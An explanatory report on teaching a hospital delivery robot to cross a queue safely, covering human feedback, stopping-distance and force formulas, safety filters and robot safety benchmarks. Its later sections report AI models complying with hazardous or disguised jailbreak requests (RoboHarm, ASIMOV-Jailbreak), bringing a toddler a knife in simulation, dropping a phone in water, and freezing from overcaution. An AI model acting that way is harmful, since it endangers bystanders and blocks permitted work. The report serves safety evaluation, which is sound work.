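The APPL courses had no rules that the robot could break without hitting something. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues studied such rules at Brown University in 2022, in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal on a grid of 50 coloured cells while staying out of prohibited rooms. Computer programs acted as the teacher, and at each step they either named the right action or scored the one the robot had taken.

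The robot learned from both signals by adjusting the reward it assigned to each colour. For a score *f*, it reduced

loss = −f × log π(action | state)

Scores work much as they do in COACH, and an instruction works like a score of +1 for the named action, even if the robot did something else. This puts the two signals on the same scale, so a program can add them.

The robot tended to break fewer rules with more instruction and to reach its goal more often with more scoring. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% scoring seemed the best compromise, but changing the proportions made only a modest difference.

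The way the teacher scored mattered more. When the teacher compared each step with a fixed standard, the robot learned to reach the goal with few violations, provided that it gave enough weight to future rewards. When the scores depended on the robot's current policy and its long-term consequences, the robot either reached the goal but broke many rules, or followed the rules but rarely reached the goal. The two kinds of teacher differed in two ways, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the worse results. The results are still a reason to tell the nurse what her scores should mean before combining them with her instructions.

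The simulated teachers chose at random whether to instruct or score, which a person wouldn't do. The researchers expect people's more systematic choices to work at least as well, but they haven't tested this. The five colours in the experiment are also far simpler than a hospital's customs.

### Demonstrations, coaching and practice

Physical Intelligence has used staged teaching on a much larger scale. Its method, Recap, improves a vision-language-action model that has already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in the technical paper on π∗0.6, describe the steps:

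1. Train the model further on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.
2. Let the robot attempt the task. An expert supervises some attempts and takes over when the robot makes a mistake.
3. Have people mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Train a second network to predict how many steps remain until success.
5. Use those predictions to label each action as positive or negative, then retrain the model on all the data with the labels attached.
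6. Ask the model for positive actions, and repeat from step 2 if necessary.

The labels in step 5 depend on the advantage, which here means how much better things went than the second network predicted. Each step costs 1, so

advantage = predicted steps remaining before − steps taken − predicted steps remaining after

Suppose the network predicts 60 more steps. Ten steps later it predicts 35, so the advantage is 60 − 10 − 35 = +15. If it instead predicts 55, the advantage is −5. The program labels an action positive if its advantage is above a threshold set for the task. It always labels the expert's corrections positive, even if their advantage is not above the threshold.

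Recap more than doubled the number of successful espressos per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. It had a similar effect on folding varied laundry. For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts, with no corrections, increased output by 50%. Box assembly used 600 unsupervised attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Its output fell after the first round, then reached about twice its starting level after the second.

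The main experiments don't compare the same task with and without corrections, so they can't show how much the expert's work added. Amin and colleagues expect corrections to fix large mistakes but not subtle ones, because taking over is disruptive and even experts do it inconsistently.

These tests measured task success and speed, not conduct towards people, so the arms could have startled people without lowering their scores. The same reward might even teach the hospital team's delivery robot to be rude. Suppose the robot waited at the queue in earlier runs, so the network predicts 60 steps to the goal. If the robot now pushes through and arrives in 30, the advantage is +30 and the program labels the pushing positive. The team could avoid this by marking any run in which the robot frightened or obstructed somebody as a failure, which carries a large penalty.

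Physical Intelligence has since published two successors. *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) keeps the large model fixed and trains a small network to edit its actions, optionally with human corrections. A robot got much faster at plugging in an Ethernet cable after 15 minutes of practice data, collected in a two-hour session. *π0.7* (2026) describes a general model that matches the separately trained Recap models at their own tasks. It learned partly from their recorded attempts, including poor ones, labeled for speed and quality. In October 2026, the company began letting outside developers adapt its latest models to their own robots.

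The successors' tests also involve handling objects, but the labelling could be useful in the corridor. The team could keep its recordings of bad crossings and label them as bad instead of throwing them away.

### What the teacher thinks the robot has learned

A teacher's behaviour depends on what she believes the robot has learned, and she can easily be wrong. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) reviewed 20 studies with this in mind in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*. In some, the robot wasn't learning, but its gaze and scripted responses suggested that it was. People wasted effort exaggerating their movements and changing their timing to help it.

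When a robot learns only after the teaching has finished, its teachers can't see what is missing, so they tend to give repetitive or overly safe demonstrations. In one study in the review, following demonstrations with preference comparisons produced a better model and more satisfied users than demonstrations alone. In another, people valued variety more when the robot simply moved to a new position between demonstrations. Dallas and colleagues conclude that the timing of feedback matters more than its amount, at least for robots that learn while they work. They drew their 20 studies from a single reference list, so these findings are useful leads but not settled.

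The hospital team would probably retrain its robot overnight. The nurse might correct it at the coffee queue, see it make the same mistake ten minutes later and conclude that correcting it is pointless. The team should tell her when the robot will next update, and afterwards show her which of her corrections changed its behavior. The review found that showing teachers more of the learning process can also give them more work, so a short message may be better than a dashboard.

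Her standards will also change as the robot improves, as they did for the trainers of the virtual dog. By the fourth week, she may rate driving as "bad" that she would have praised in the first. The team could have her rescore a few old clips each week and adjust for any change in her scores.

### Teaching by talking

Speech can supply the reasons that demonstrations leave out. The nurse can say in one sentence whether she keeps left by custom or to avoid the coffee counter. She can also say when an exception applies, such as for an emergency drug. Scheutz adds in *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning* that spoken teaching needs little preparation, lets the teacher quickly check what the robot has understood and lets the robot ask for help.

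Physical Intelligence's π0.7 shows that coaching in words can work for handling objects. When asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, the robot did only part of the job, but it did much better when somebody talked it through the steps. The researchers then used the instructions from several coached attempts to train a second model to instruct the robot, which improved at the task without a human coach or any new remote-controlled demonstrations.

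A robot that understands speech seems to understand much more than it does. Scheutz expects people to credit such robots with common sense and leave out whatever seems obvious, such as not pointing a knife at someone while moving towards them. People also give sloppy instructions, which another person would silently correct. If the nurse says "go round the back of the queue", she probably won't add that the robot shouldn't squeeze between a patient and his drip stand. If the robot then does so, it will be hard to tell whether her teaching or its learning was at fault, and she may blame herself. The team could reduce this risk by having the robot describe its plan before moving, and by writing down the obvious rules themselves instead of relying on the nurse to mention them.

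### An illustrative budget for ten hours

Suppose the nurse can spare ten hours to teach the queue crossing. The figures below are invented to illustrate the planning. Each crossing takes three minutes, including the drive back to the start, and each comparison takes 30 seconds.

| Activity | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the errand and practising with the joystick | 0.5 | A list of reasons and exceptions |
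| Demonstrating crossings | 3 | 60 crossings |
| Supervising and taking over | 4 | 80 crossings, 22 with corrections |
| Comparing pairs of clips | 1.5 | 180 choices |
| Reviewing late takeovers and rescoring old clips | 1 | Corrected labels |

The nurse should include long and short queues, wheelchairs, and people with their backs to the robot in the 60 demonstrations. She should divide the supervision into four one-hour sessions, with the robot retrained after each, so that she is correcting its current mistakes. If she takes over in 10 of the 20 crossings in the first session, then in 6, 4 and 2 in the later ones, she takes over 22 times in total.

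The comparisons come last because they are most useful when both clips are acceptable. With 180 choices, the team could adjust perhaps three settings, such as speed, clearance and waiting time, using 60 for each. If she prefers the slower crossing in 48 of 60 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for how often she prefers it is roughly 70% to 90%. That is precise enough to choose a speed, but it reflects only her taste, so the team would still need visitors' opinions.

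The plan should change if the takeovers don't become rarer. If she still has to step in ten times in the third session, the robot may be unable to sense whatever she is reacting to, and the team should check this before using more of her time. A team that kept its geometric planner and taught only the planner's settings, as APPL did, might need half an hour of demonstrations. She could then spend the other two and a half hours supervising 50 more crossings when the corridor is busiest.

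## Add limits that teaching cannot override

In the illustrative budget, the nurse still took over in two of the last 20 crossings. After she goes home, the robot will keep working with nobody there to take over.

More teaching would make errors rarer, but a busy robot makes so many decisions that even rare errors happen every day. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them are mistakes.

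Training also lets a robot trade harm against progress. Suppose a reward function subtracts 50 points for a collision. A 1% chance of a collision then lowers the expected reward by half a point, so the trained robot will take that chance for any shortcut worth more than half a point. Raising the penalty only raises that threshold. A fixed limit is not part of this calculation, so no amount of progress can outweigh it. Daniele Pucci, who runs the humanoid maker Generative Bionics, similarly distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026).

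### Leave enough room to stop

An industrial robot can avoid driving into people if it always stops before anyone could reach it. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people, gives the distance to keep:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + allowances

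The person keeps walking the whole time. The robot travels at full speed until it reacts, then brakes. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption when nothing measures their real speed. The robot is moving at 1.0 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and covers 0.15 metres while braking:

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 m

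The allowances cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and how far somebody can reach past the sensor before it detects them. The allowance for reach can be large, because a laser scanner near the floor detects ankles, and a hand may be most of a metre ahead of them. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safety sensors, added at least 0.85 metres for scanners like this, which would nearly double the total to 1.74 metres.

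The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the 2016 specification into its second part. A hospital delivery robot isn't an industrial robot, so the standard doesn't bind the team, but the same calculation applies to any machine that brakes. The table repeats the calculation at lower speeds, with the same reaction time and braking strength, before adding any allowances. The last column shows the gap that a robot half a metre wide needs to pass between two people.

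| Robot's speed | Time to stop | Distance to keep | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.30 s | 0.89 m | 2.28 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.49 m | 1.48 m |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.06 s | 0.28 m | 1.06 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.03 s | 0.22 m | 0.94 m |

In a queue with people 0.5 to 1.5 metres apart, the robot could pass through the widest gaps at 0.2 metres per second, but through hardly any of them at 0.5 metres per second. Slowing below 0.2 metres per second helps little, because most of the remaining distance is how far a person walks while the robot reacts.

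The formula doesn't make the robot pleasant to be near. A distance of 0.28 metres is well inside the 0.45 metres that Francis and colleagues call intimate. The formula also can't stop somebody from walking into a stationary robot.

Some designers replace the formula with fixed thresholds. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) gives rules for a humanoid, based on the protective measures in the 2025 standard. The robot may use at most 30% of its top speed when someone is within 1.0 metre, and must stop when someone is within 0.5 metres. Thresholds like these are easy to test but suit only robots that brake quickly enough. At 0.3 metres per second, the robot in the worked example would need 0.35 metres to stop, leaving 0.15 metres for allowances. A heavier robot with weaker brakes might need more than 0.5 metres.

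### Limit the force of a touch

An arm that hands a patient a cup can't keep 0.89 metres away. For such cases, the 2016 specification permits contact but limits its force, as does the 2025 standard. The limits depend on the part of the body and on whether the person can move away. For the chest, the 2016 table gives 140 newtons if the robot pins the person against something and 280 for a brief bump. For the lower leg, it gives 130 and 260. A team designing a real arm should take its values from the current edition.

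Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring:

speed limit = force limit / √(stiffness × effective mass)

1 / effective mass = 1 / robot's mass + 1 / mass of the body part

For an arm, the robot's mass is half the weight of its moving parts plus whatever it carries. Suppose that comes to 10 kilograms. The specification gives the chest a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, so the effective mass is 8 kilograms and the limit for a brief bump is

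280 / √(25,000 × 8) = 0.63 m/s

The same calculation can check the delivery robot's speed. If the robot weighs 50 kilograms and hits a lower leg, for which the specification gives an effective mass of 75 kilograms and a stiffness of 60,000 newtons per metre, the limit is 0.19 metres per second. The robot can therefore cross a fairly narrow gap at about 0.2 metres per second, and a bump at that speed would be close to the permitted force. A soft bumper would lower the stiffness and allow more speed.

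Speed limits alone don't make contact safe. The corner of a tray concentrates the force on a small area, so the specification also limits pressure. If the robot pins a leg against a wall, it must detect the resistance and back off, because its motors can keep pushing even after a slow approach. The specification's limits are meant for working adults, and a frail patient could lose their balance at a much lower force.

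### Safety filters

A safety filter is a separate program that checks each action from a policy and blocks or alters unsafe ones. Some filters use a control barrier function, a formula for how much safety margin the robot has left.

Suppose the robot is driving straight towards a visitor who is standing still, and it must never come closer than 0.5 metres. If d is the distance between them, the margin is h = d − 0.5. The filter requires

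rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

This lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out. The margin shrinks at the robot's speed v, so the rule becomes

v ≤ α × (d − 0.5)

With α set to 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, 0.6 at 1.1 metres and 0.2 at 0.7 metres. At 0.5 metres it must stop. If the policy outputs a constant 0.6 metres per second, the filter starts slowing the robot at 1.1 metres. The margin beyond 0.5 metres then shrinks from 0.60 metres to 0.22 after one second and 0.08 after two, and never quite reaches zero.

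With α set to 4, the filter would not act until the robot was 0.65 metres from the visitor, and the robot would then brake four times as hard. Both settings keep the robot at least half a metre away, but the visitor would probably find α = 4 alarming. The hospital team could therefore fix the half-metre limit and use people's comparisons to choose α.

The rule is harder to satisfy when the visitor walks towards the robot. If she approaches at 1.0 metre per second, the permitted speed at 1.1 metres is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 metres per second, so the robot has to reverse. If somebody is behind it, no action satisfies the rule for both people, and the best it can do is stop. The simple rule also assumes the robot can change speed instantly, so a practical version subtracts the braking distance from the margin. When the robot can also steer, the filter searches for the action closest to the policy's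 chosen action that satisfies the rule for every person.

A *shield* is simpler, because it either allows an action or vetoes it and substitutes a safe one, such as waiting. It has to account for what the robot can still do after the action. Suppose an action would leave the robot 0.6 metres from a visitor, still moving at 1.0 metre per second. The robot would be outside the half-metre limit, but it would need another 0.25 metres to react and stop. The shield must veto the action, because no later action could keep the robot outside the limit.

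Filters complicate the teaching because the policy may get credit for a speed the filter set. This can happen if the nurse presses "good" in response to the filter slowing the robot down. The log should therefore record both the policy's original command and the action the robot took. The team should also count how often the filter acts, because a robot that relies on its filter at every crossing still has a bad policy.

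### What the limits cost

Strict limits can bring back the frozen robot problem, as a wide clearance did for the conventional planner in Kretzschmar and colleagues' simulation. At the coffee queue, a fixed clearance of half a metre on each side would require a gap of 1.5 metres. The filter would hold the robot back until somebody stepped aside, but it cannot prompt anyone to move, so the policy has to provide the slow approach and the "excuse me".

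A clearance that shrinks as the robot slows is a better compromise than one fixed distance. The team might require 0.9 metres plus allowances at full speed but much less at 0.2 metres per second, when the robot can stop almost at once. The team would still need to test whether people accept the robot being that close.

A filter also depends on detecting people accurately. If the sensor overestimates the distance to a visitor by 0.3 metres, a filter with a half-metre limit will let the robot come within 0.2 metres of her. If the sensor misses her entirely, the filter will allow full speed. Bajrami and colleagues used a depth camera without a safety rating, so one of their rules halts the robot if the camera disconnects. That rule does not help when a working camera fails to detect somebody.

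One remedy is to treat every object as a possible person. The filter then needs only the distance to each object, and it is much easier to measure distance reliably than to tell whether something is human. However, the robot will also move very slowly past objects such as chairs.

The robot also has to account for people it can't see yet. Suppose someone could step out of a doorway 0.7 metres ahead. By the protective-distance formula, the robot in the worked example could stop in time only at about 0.77 metres per second or less, before allowances. It therefore has to slow down near doorways even when the corridor is empty.

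### Split the work between a large model and a controller

A distance limit treats a visitor the same as a patient attached to a drip stand. Vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, can tell them apart but are too slow to steer a robot around them. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, June 2026) describes splitting the work between such a model and a faster controller. The model interprets the scene and supplies goals, restrictions and the weights for a cost function, which takes between hundreds of milliseconds and several seconds. The controller plans the movement about ten times a second or more, reusing the model's latest output until a new one arrives.

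The controller looks for the path with the lowest weighted cost, including terms for progress, social behaviour and making the robot's intentions clear. It considers only paths that meet its limits:

distance to every obstacle ≥ d_obs

distance to every person's predicted position ≥ d_min

In the corridor, the large model might recognise the queue, set a goal just short of it and raise the weight on social behaviour. If this takes two seconds, a robot driving at 0.4 metres per second covers 0.8 metres. If a child steps out during that time, the controller can start to respond within 0.1 seconds, in which the robot moves at most four centimetres. Even MAction-SocialNav, one of the efficient models in the survey, processes only about 1.5 images a second, so a person and a robot approaching each other at a combined 2 metres per second would be 1.3 metres closer by the next image.

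One existing system, VLM-Social-Nav, works much like this. It asks a large model which movement would be socially appropriate and penalizes departures from the answer, while an ordinary planner still chooses the action. Cai and colleagues also mention a benchmark on which such models had difficulty identifying where people were and how they related to each other, so the planner should be able to handle a wrong answer.

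This design has two safety weaknesses. Its clearance limit uses each person's predicted position, whereas the industrial formula assumes that someone may walk straight at the robot. The large model can also set some of the hard limits. The hospital team should let the model tighten these limits, for example around a wheelchair, but never loosen them. The team should also make the model's output expire, because a person may now be standing at a goal position that was clear three seconds ago.

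Bajrami and colleagues tested whether language models could enforce numerical limits themselves. They gave four models written safety rules and ran 40 sessions of 100 commands with artificial sensor readings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash committed few or no violations, but GPT-4o-mini committed up to 13 in a session. Shortening the conversation history reduced the three cloud models' other lapses by 42–57% but raised GPT-4o-mini's violations from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. Only Gemini consistently slowed to the permitted 30% instead of, for example, refusing to move.

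These were small models, and larger ones may do better. But a few lines of ordinary code can compare a distance with 0.5 metres correctly every time, so there is little reason to use a language model for this. Bajrami and colleagues recommend simple monitors for hard limits and language models for rules that are hard to express in numbers, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first.

A large model can still provide an extra layer of protection. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's reasoning model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that a similar feature in the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 was not a guaranteed safety-rated system. It compares safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but can still stop an accident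 when stacked. Stacking layers works best when they fail for different reasons. If the large model and the safety filter share a camera, for example, a dirty lens can disable both.

### Stopping a robot that can fall over

All of these limits depend on the robot being able to stop safely. A wheeled robot can cut power to its motors and apply its brakes. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person it was stopping for. The tip of a rigid 1.7-metre pole toppling from upright would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. A robot would probably fold at the joints and fall differently, but it could still hurt anyone within reach.

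The safer sequence is to stop walking, keep balancing, lower the body and only then cut the power. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Digit 5, a humanoid for warehouses and factories that Agility Robotics introduced in September 2026. The robot monitors its surroundings for people and responds by moving out of the way, stopping or lowering itself into a seated position. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. In a promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

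The person may keep walking while the robot sits down. If a humanoid took 0.1 seconds to react and 1.5 seconds to sit, somebody approaching at 1.6 metres per second would cover 2.56 metres before the robot was seated. It would have to detect people much farther away than the wheeled robot does, or stand still and balance when they are already close. A seated robot also takes up floor space, so it could become another obstruction in the hospital corridor.

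A flat battery also cuts the power, so Bajrami and colleagues' rules require their humanoid to begin sitting down within ten seconds of its charge dropping below 15%. Hardware faults happen with less warning. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that some covered controllers that handle faults and falls, but that research had been slow to adopt key safety standards.

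### Recognising dangerous instructions

A robot can respect every distance and force limit and still do something dangerous. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a collision-free path may still end with an electronic device in water. In the paper's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 used a robot arm to drop a phone into a bowl of water. Preventing this requires a system that takes into account what the objects are.

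Google DeepMind tests this understanding with a family of benchmarks called ASIMOV. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts:

- 319 written scenarios based on American hospital injury reports, such as a child with a grandmother's pill in his mouth. The model has to identify the risk and judge whether an action would reduce it.
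- 287 generated videos in which a safe situation turns dangerous. The model has to recognise the risk and find the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury.
- 164 images, each with a physical limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". The model has to point to objects the robot can handle.

The best models then available from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified 92.3% of the written risks on average. GPT-5 scored 40% lower on video and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27% lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to intervene was off by 0.75 seconds on average, enough time for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second to cover 1.2 metres. In the image test, models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller, faster models generally did worse, which matters because a robot needs quick answers.

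Those models are now more than a year old, and Google DeepMind has since extended the tests. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. The latest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, was released on 10 November 2026 and tests whether a robot resists unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. For example, a prankster in the hospital might tell the delivery robot to drive at the queue as part of a brake test.

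EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Google claimed 99.5% jailbreak resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. Google didn't identify the 99.5% as a score on the new benchmark. Even at that rate, one disguised request in 200 would succeed, so a prankster who kept trying could eventually get one through.

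Tests on real arms have produced much worse results, even with undisguised requests. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark that gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a robot model called MolmoAct2 five deliberately hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the researchers divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time, and the other 280 trials produced only two refusals. A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to carry out the task, so these figures don't show how often the arms would have hurt somebody.

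A model may also recognise a danger described in writing but miss it while controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. In written versions, the models nearly always behaved safely. When they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. A hospital team still shouldn't treat a good score on written questions as evidence that the robot is safe.

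*LEASH* adds a shield that checks the meaning of an action as well as its movement. A separate model uses the camera images to score safety before the robot accepts a task, before each action, and before steps that are hard to undo, such as opening the gripper or pouring. If the score is too low, the shield stops the task or blocks the action and makes the robot plan again. The researchers first tried a general-purpose model for these checks, but each check took about 20 seconds and a task needed at least ten. They switched to a faster kind of model that only gives scores or picks from set answers.

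Zhu and colleagues tested six large models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Without the shield, the models' harm rates ranged from 9% to 77%. These rates include potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. With the shield, all six models had lower rates, and four caused no harm on the physical robot. Thirteen physical tasks are too few to show that harm would be rare in a hospital. The judge is also a learned model that can approve the wrong action.

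Some of the large models also became overly cautious when a real person was present, although they had worked smoothly in similar simulated scenes. This resembles the frozen robot problem, but relaxing the clearance wouldn't fix it because the cause is the model's judgement, not a distance limit. The hospital team would have to test the whole system with real people in the corridor.

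## Test the robot with people and weigh the safety evidence

The team should run simpler tests before putting the robot in the corridor with real people. These tests will expose most of the robot's faults before it can hurt anyone. The table lists the usual tests, ordered by how much of the real situation each one includes.

| Test | What the people around the robot do | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|
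| Replayed recordings | Repeat what they did for somebody else | Whether each planned action looks sensible |
| Simulation | Follow a program's rules | Whether small errors build up over a run |
| Virtual reality | React to a robot that can't touch them | How people respond to its movements |
| Laboratory trial | React to a real robot in a staged scene | Whether sensors, brakes and behaviour work together |
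| Supervised field trial | Go about their business near a robot with a minder | Whether the behaviour suits real crowds and customs |
| Service | Go about their business | How often rare harm happens |

### Why replay can't show how people react

Suppose the nurse drove the robot up to the coffee queue and stopped a metre short, and two visitors stepped apart three seconds later. The team replays this recording with two new policies. One drives at the queue without slowing and arrives before the visitors have moved, so the replay records a collision, although real visitors might have jumped clear. The other policy stops four metres away and waits. The recorded visitors still step apart, because they were responding to the nurse's driving, and the policy is scored as having crossed politely. In the corridor, probably nobody would have moved for a robot waiting four metres away.

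A replay test can therefore underestimate or overestimate a policy's safety. It is still an easy way to compare versions of a policy on identical scenes, and SALSA used it to measure its 86% drop in near-collisions.

Simulated people react only in the ways they were programmed to. If they always give way, a robot that pushes through every queue will appear to perform very well.

### Better predictions don't guarantee a better robot

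Many robots predict where people will walk, and researchers usually score these predictions on recordings. The standard score is average displacement error, the mean distance between a person's predicted and real positions over T time steps:

error = (1/T) Σ |predicted position − real position|

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, tested whether robots with lower prediction error behave better around people. They ran the same experiment at the University of Michigan and at LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse. Two people at a time built towers of blocks on small tables in a space 3.5 metres square, while a robot drove from table to table, supposedly to monitor their progress. The researchers used a slim 24.5-kilogram Stretch robot in Michigan and a 227-kilogram PR2 in Toulouse, both limited to 0.3 metres per second.

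Each pair completed five trials, which lasted almost three and a half minutes on average. Only the prediction method changed between trials. After excluding sessions with technical faults, the researchers had data from 80 people, 40 at each site.

In one trial the robot ignored people. In each of the others it used one of the four methods in the table, which gives each method's average error in metres over the next 4.8 seconds.

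| Prediction | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| People stand still | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| People keep their speed and direction | **1.15** | **0.93** |
| Neural network trained on pedestrian recordings (HST) | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| People and robot cooperate to avoid each other (CoHAN) | 1.51 | 0.95 |

When the error was lower, people moved more smoothly, but they and the robot together did less work per second. Error was not significantly linked to how uncomfortable people felt or how demanding they found the task.

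The robot that ignored people reached its goals faster than any other version, and its team got more done than the teams with HST or CoHAN. People also moved most smoothly around it, and some said it seemed more predictable. But people felt more discomfort with it than with HST. A developer who looked only at productivity would have chosen this robot. A replay test would probably have rejected it, because recorded people can't step out of its way.

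The error score is a poor guide partly because equal errors can have very different consequences. Suppose one prediction gets a person's speed right but places their path 0.52 metres too far to the side. Another gets the path right but underestimates their speed by 0.2 metres per second. Over 12 steps of 0.4 seconds, both have an average error of 0.52 metres. But with the second prediction, the robot may calculate that it has time to cross in front of the person, who will be almost a metre further on than predicted after 4.8 seconds. Stratton and colleagues found that predictions with the same average error varied widely in how well they matched people's speed and direction.

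They also measured how much the robot and the people each did to avoid collisions. Their score is positive for moving to prevent a future collision, zero for changing nothing, and negative for moving towards one. In Toulouse, the robot averaged 0.183 and the people 0.024. In Michigan, the robot averaged 0.032 and the people −0.041, so people there tended to leave the avoiding to the robot. This probably explains why CoHAN, which assumes equal cooperation, predicted so badly in Michigan.

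Stratton and colleagues suspect that the small Stretch was easier to ignore than the massive PR2, though the two groups also differed in age and culture. People in Michigan often reached around the robot to place a block, and it sometimes got stuck beside the table they needed. The hospital team's plan relies on visitors stepping aside, so the team needs to check that they will for a robot of this size.

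The experiment has limits. A motion-capture system gave the robots everyone's exact position, information no hospital robot will have. The participants were all under 40 and, on average, had a fair amount of experience with robots. Engineers wrote the controller by hand, so HST's predictions were the only learned part of the comparison.

### Where the rater stands

A robot movement that looks harmless from above can feel unpleasant to someone a metre away. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used virtual-reality headsets to show 24 people a robot driving past two groups of pedestrians. Participants watched from overhead, from the position of the pedestrian nearest the robot's path, or from that of the farthest pedestrian in the same group. The robot passed 0.95 metres from the nearest pedestrian and about 2.5 metres from the farthest.

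The robot followed a path from a geometric planner, a path from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, or the learned path with a nod towards the viewer. Each participant saw all nine combinations and rated the robot on a seven-point scale for sociability (such as "friendly" and "trustworthy") and disturbance (such as "scary" and "creepy"). Each cell gives sociability first, then disturbance.

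| View | Planner | Learned path | Learned path with nod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 3.90 / 2.39 | 3.99 / 2.31 | 3.99 / 2.07 |
| Farthest pedestrian | 3.96 / 2.29 | 4.00 / 1.92 | 4.71 / 2.47 |
| Nearest pedestrian | 3.15 / 2.80 | 3.50 / 2.51 | 4.48 / 2.91 |

Averaged over the three behaviours, disturbance was rated 2.7 from the nearest position, significantly higher than the 2.3 from overhead and the 2.2 from the farthest position. The robot also seemed less sociable from the nearest position than from the farthest, but sociability did not differ significantly between the nearest and overhead views (p = 0.21). The effect of viewpoint on disturbance was modest, about half a point, and even the nearest viewers gave ratings well below the middle of the scale.

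This is a reason to be cautious about studies that use overhead animations, such as the one in which 70 people rated 24 robot runs. When the hospital team asks people to compare simulated crossings, it should show them the view from the nearest place in the queue.

The nod raised sociability by almost a full point for the nearest viewer but didn't reduce disturbance. The robot also slowed to 60% of its normal speed while nodding, so some of the benefit may have come from slowing down. The researchers used virtual reality to isolate the effect of viewpoint, so the study left out the noise and physical presence of a real machine. They expect that a real robot might provoke stronger reactions.

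### From the laboratory to the field

In a laboratory trial, *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) tested a real parcel robot intended for apartment buildings in Toyota Woven City, a test town in Japan. Forty-two company employees walked through a mock hallway while the robot drove itself and an operator watched. The robot had learned to detect people, but engineers wrote its social behaviour by hand. When someone approached within eight metres, the robot moved to the left side of the hallway.

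People meeting the robot head-on rated this early move 5.15 out of 7 for safety and 5.49 for smoothness, significantly higher than stopping, slowing down or keeping a constant speed. At a blind corner, where the robot couldn't see eight metres ahead, no behaviour was clearly better than the others. The team would therefore learn little about the corner from a good result in the straight part of the hospital corridor before it.

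Shiba and colleagues turned away anyone who had been traumatised by an experience with robots, and excluded one participant who deliberately provoked the robot. Those choices are reasonable for an experiment, but a hospital can't screen its visitors, and the exclusions may have raised the scores. In the viewpoint study, Agrawal and colleagues found that anxiety about interacting with robots accounted for 39% of the variation in people's sociability ratings.

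A field trial includes people who are anxious around the robot and people who provoke it. It is also expensive, hard to repeat and potentially dangerous, so the robot needs a minder. Agrawal and colleagues recommend the intercept study, in which a researcher stops people just after they have met the robot and asks them about it. They cite one in which researchers questioned pedestrians about a cleaning robot at a train station. The hospital team could do the same beyond the coffee counter. It should also count every takeover by the minder as a failed crossing, because otherwise those takeovers will make an unsafe robot look safe.

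### What the studies of human feedback measured

Before running their experiment on voluntary feedback, Coroiu and colleagues reviewed studies of robots that learn from human feedback. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work from 2020 to 2025, and 20 of the 199 records they found met their criteria.

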